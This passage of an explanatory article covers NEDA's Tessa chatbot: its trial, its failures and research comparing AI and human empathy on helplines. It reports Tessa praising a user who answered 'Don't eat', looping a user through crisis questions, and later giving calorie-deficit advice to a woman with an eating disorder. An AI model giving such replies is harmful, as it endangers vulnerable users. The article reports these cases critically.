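*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 700 women to use Tessa or join a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen 0.19 standard deviations further in the Tessa group than in the waiting-list group, a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Tessa user did better than about 58 per cent of the women on the waiting list. Tessa users also had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder, but their depression and anxiety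 improved no more than the other group's. These results are respectable for a cheap prevention programme, but they provide no evidence that Tessa could help someone already ill or do as well as a volunteer.

Scripted replies could also go badly wrong. Tessa once asked a user for a small healthy eating goal, and she answered, "Don't eat." The chatbot told her to pat herself on the back for her hard work. The researchers changed the reply to thank users for thinking about the question, which was less harmful but still didn't address her answer. Another user wrote that she was only hurting herself with negative conversations about her body. The words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis questions, and Tessa asked if she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the chatbot kept her in a loop until she gave up.

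Chan and colleagues found these mistakes by reading the transcripts, which took no more than 60 hours over six months. They recommended that someone keep reading transcripts even after the program was finished, in case a later change introduced new errors.

### How Tessa came to give diet advice

A later change did introduce new errors. In a 2022 upgrade, Cass, which operated Tessa, added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions in new words. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told the charity about it and the charity would not have approved it.

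In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice could encourage an eating disorder, though a doctor might say something similar to an overweight patient. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the charity screenshots.

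Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen that kind of comment before, according to The Washington Times (2023). That may be true of calorie targets, but in October 2022 the head of another eating-disorders charity had complained that Tessa was telling people to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps, and NEDA had passed on her screenshots. Cass said this reply came from the script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it, so evidently no one had a reliable record of what the chatbot could say.

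*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used an AI program to judge whether a user's comment was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues did call it a hybrid. The paper gives Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence, but a fixed script can easily produce such replies. In the original version, AI helped choose between prewritten replies but did not compose any.

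Current models are much better at taking account of who is asking, so the episode is a poor guide to what they can do. It is more useful as a warning about suppliers, because the public got a different product from the one tested in the trial. A charity that buys a chatbot today could have the same problem whenever the supplier replaces the underlying model, unless the contract requires notice of the change and the charity repeats its tests.

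### What the charity offers now

NEDA's *Get Help* page offers a screening questionnaire, a directory of treatment providers and a list of free or low-cost support. It refers people who want to talk to someone to helplines run by three other organisations. It refers people in crisis to 988 or Crisis Text Line, the charity behind the meal-delivery company's reply tool.

Some callers may get better help if they are referred to other helplines. Licensed therapists who specialise in eating disorders run one of these, according to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders' *Find Eating Disorder Treatment*. Another offers emotional support as well as referrals, according to ANAD's *Eating Disorders Helpline*. Both open only on weekdays, as NEDA's phone line did. But a referral helps only those who follow it up, and a frightened child who has finally contacted one organisation may not try a second.

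### Judging a reply from the outside

Readers who compare written replies from people and AI often prefer the AI's, although NEDA's staff insisted that empathy can come only from people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4, and rated how compassionate each reply was. Some of the human replies came from members of the public whom the researchers had selected for their empathy, and others from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

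| Human writers | Did participants know who wrote each reply? | AI's score (1 to 5) | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members of the public | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| Selected members of the public | Half did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Half did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

In the third experiment, the AI led by 0.83 points when participants did not know the source and by 0.38 when they did. The AI did especially well with bad experiences.

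These results are weaker evidence about crisis work than the comparison with trained volunteers suggests. Only five volunteers wrote replies, and they normally help people by phone, where they can ask questions and use their voices. They also scored no better than the selected members of the public, so the test probably doesn't measure what crisis training is meant to improve.

### Feeling heard

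The person in distress may see a reply differently from an onlooker. *AI can help people feel heard*, a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, tested this by having people describe a difficult situation of their own. Each received a reply from a person or an AI, sometimes with the source mislabelled. AI replies made people feel more heard (understood, validated and valued), but the label "AI" made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out, according to Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

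In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues isolated the label's effect in nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the same reply more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought it came from a person, according to a Hebrew University of Jerusalem (2025) summary.

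The penalty for an AI label can be fairly small. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that labelling the same advice "human" rather than "AI" raised its empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations. If one person rated each version, the one who saw "human" would give the higher rating about 58 per cent of the time. Advice labelled as the joint work of a person and AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI's alone. A helpline that tells callers its volunteers use an AI assistant might therefore face the full penalty, even if the volunteers write most of the words.

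Newer work has not always found a penalty. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI's relationship advice above people's for overall quality, understanding and the wish to help, however the advice was labelled. People may be getting used to AI, or they may care less about the author when they want advice than when they want comfort.

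In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose whether a person or an AI would respond to them. Participants imagined misfortunes and, in one of the three experiments, some happy events. They chose a person 57 to 62 per cent of the time, but rated the AI replies they received as more empathetic and thought more effort had gone into them. The AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, and about 0.2 points higher when the human replies came from Ovsyannikova's selected writers and crisis-line volunteers.

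So the quality of the human replies matters a lot. The figure of 57 to 62 per cent may also understate the preference for people, because participants chose up to 20 times and many probably tried the AI out of curiosity, which they might not do in a real crisis. In a fourth experiment, participants answered questions about their own lives, and what they chose again conflicted with what they rated highly.

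Some people may want a machine because it won't think badly of them. A girl in Greece, also 11, told NEDA's helpline she was afraid she would get into trouble for having an eating disorder. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports experiments in which employed American adults feared judgement less after support from AI, and felt better as a result. In two of the experiments, believing that the support came from AI was enough to produce this effect. Labelling a reply as AI can therefore make it easier to accept, even though the label also makes it seem less caring. But the upsets were minor, such as a rude remark, and the researchers measured well-being straight afterwards.

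### Getting better

None of this research followed people to see whether they recovered. A reply can make someone feel heard without changing anything else, and with an eating disorder, the reply someone most wants may be the wrong one. One of Tessa's users said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Warm agreement might have pleased her more than concern. Ovsyannikova and colleagues themselves warn that unconditional support from AI could reinforce harmful behaviour.

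A better measure for a helpline that refers people elsewhere would be how many of them start treatment. Only about a fifth of people with eating disorders get any. Researchers could randomly assign people who write in at night to an immediate reply from AI or an answer from a volunteer the next day, then ask them three months later whether they had seen a doctor. Both groups would have access to a crisis line. The AI might do better simply because it replies sooner. Researchers at Washington University have since tested a chatbot meant to get people with eating disorders into treatment, and *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* (2024) concludes that it has high potential.

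AI can also help the volunteers. The review *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which AI suggested wording to people replying to someone in distress. Their replies became more empathetic, especially if they had previously found it hard to express empathy, and the researchers saw no sign that they relied on the tool too much. For a helpline whose volunteers are kind but inexperienced, this may be a better use of AI than replacing them.

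### Responsibility for someone in danger

A volunteer had to comfort the suicidal 11-year-old, and someone also had to judge whether the girl was in immediate danger and whether her parents' response amounted to neglect, then decide whom to call. A staff member could take over if the volunteer couldn't handle the case. These decisions are stressful because a child may die if no one calls the authorities, but an unnecessary call may frighten a child out of ever asking for help again.

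Software can help to detect danger, and current models should do much better than a program that reacts to the words "hurting myself". But someone must still act on the warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70,000 people a year contact an AI and 1 per cent of them are in immediate danger. If the software flags 95 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it will miss 35 people and produce about 4,130 warnings a year, of which 665 are genuine. The charity would need trained staff at all hours to check about 11 warnings a day and identify the roughly one in six that are genuine.

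That is far less work than answering 190 people a day, but nearly all of it would be distressing, with lives at stake. The staff would also lose conversations like the one with the girl in Greece, who learned from the helpline that her illness was not her fault. They would need short shifts and someone to talk to afterwards, so the charity would not save money on every hour of work it cut.

AI could also alert an emergency service itself, if a charity allowed it to. The charity would still have to decide how certain the AI must be before it does so, and answer for the result. An organisation may find it hard to disown what its chatbot does. Air Canada, for example, was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about a discount.

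Closing the helpline reduced NEDA's legal risk, but the girl whose parents didn't believe her would have been in the same danger without a volunteer to tell. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer who tried Tessa and got links unrelated to her questions, asked why the charity could not have both a chatbot, available at all hours to send people in danger to a crisis line, and people to talk to everyone else. Current AI makes such a chatbot much more practical than it was in 2023, but the human helpline would still need the staff and training that NEDA's workers had asked for.
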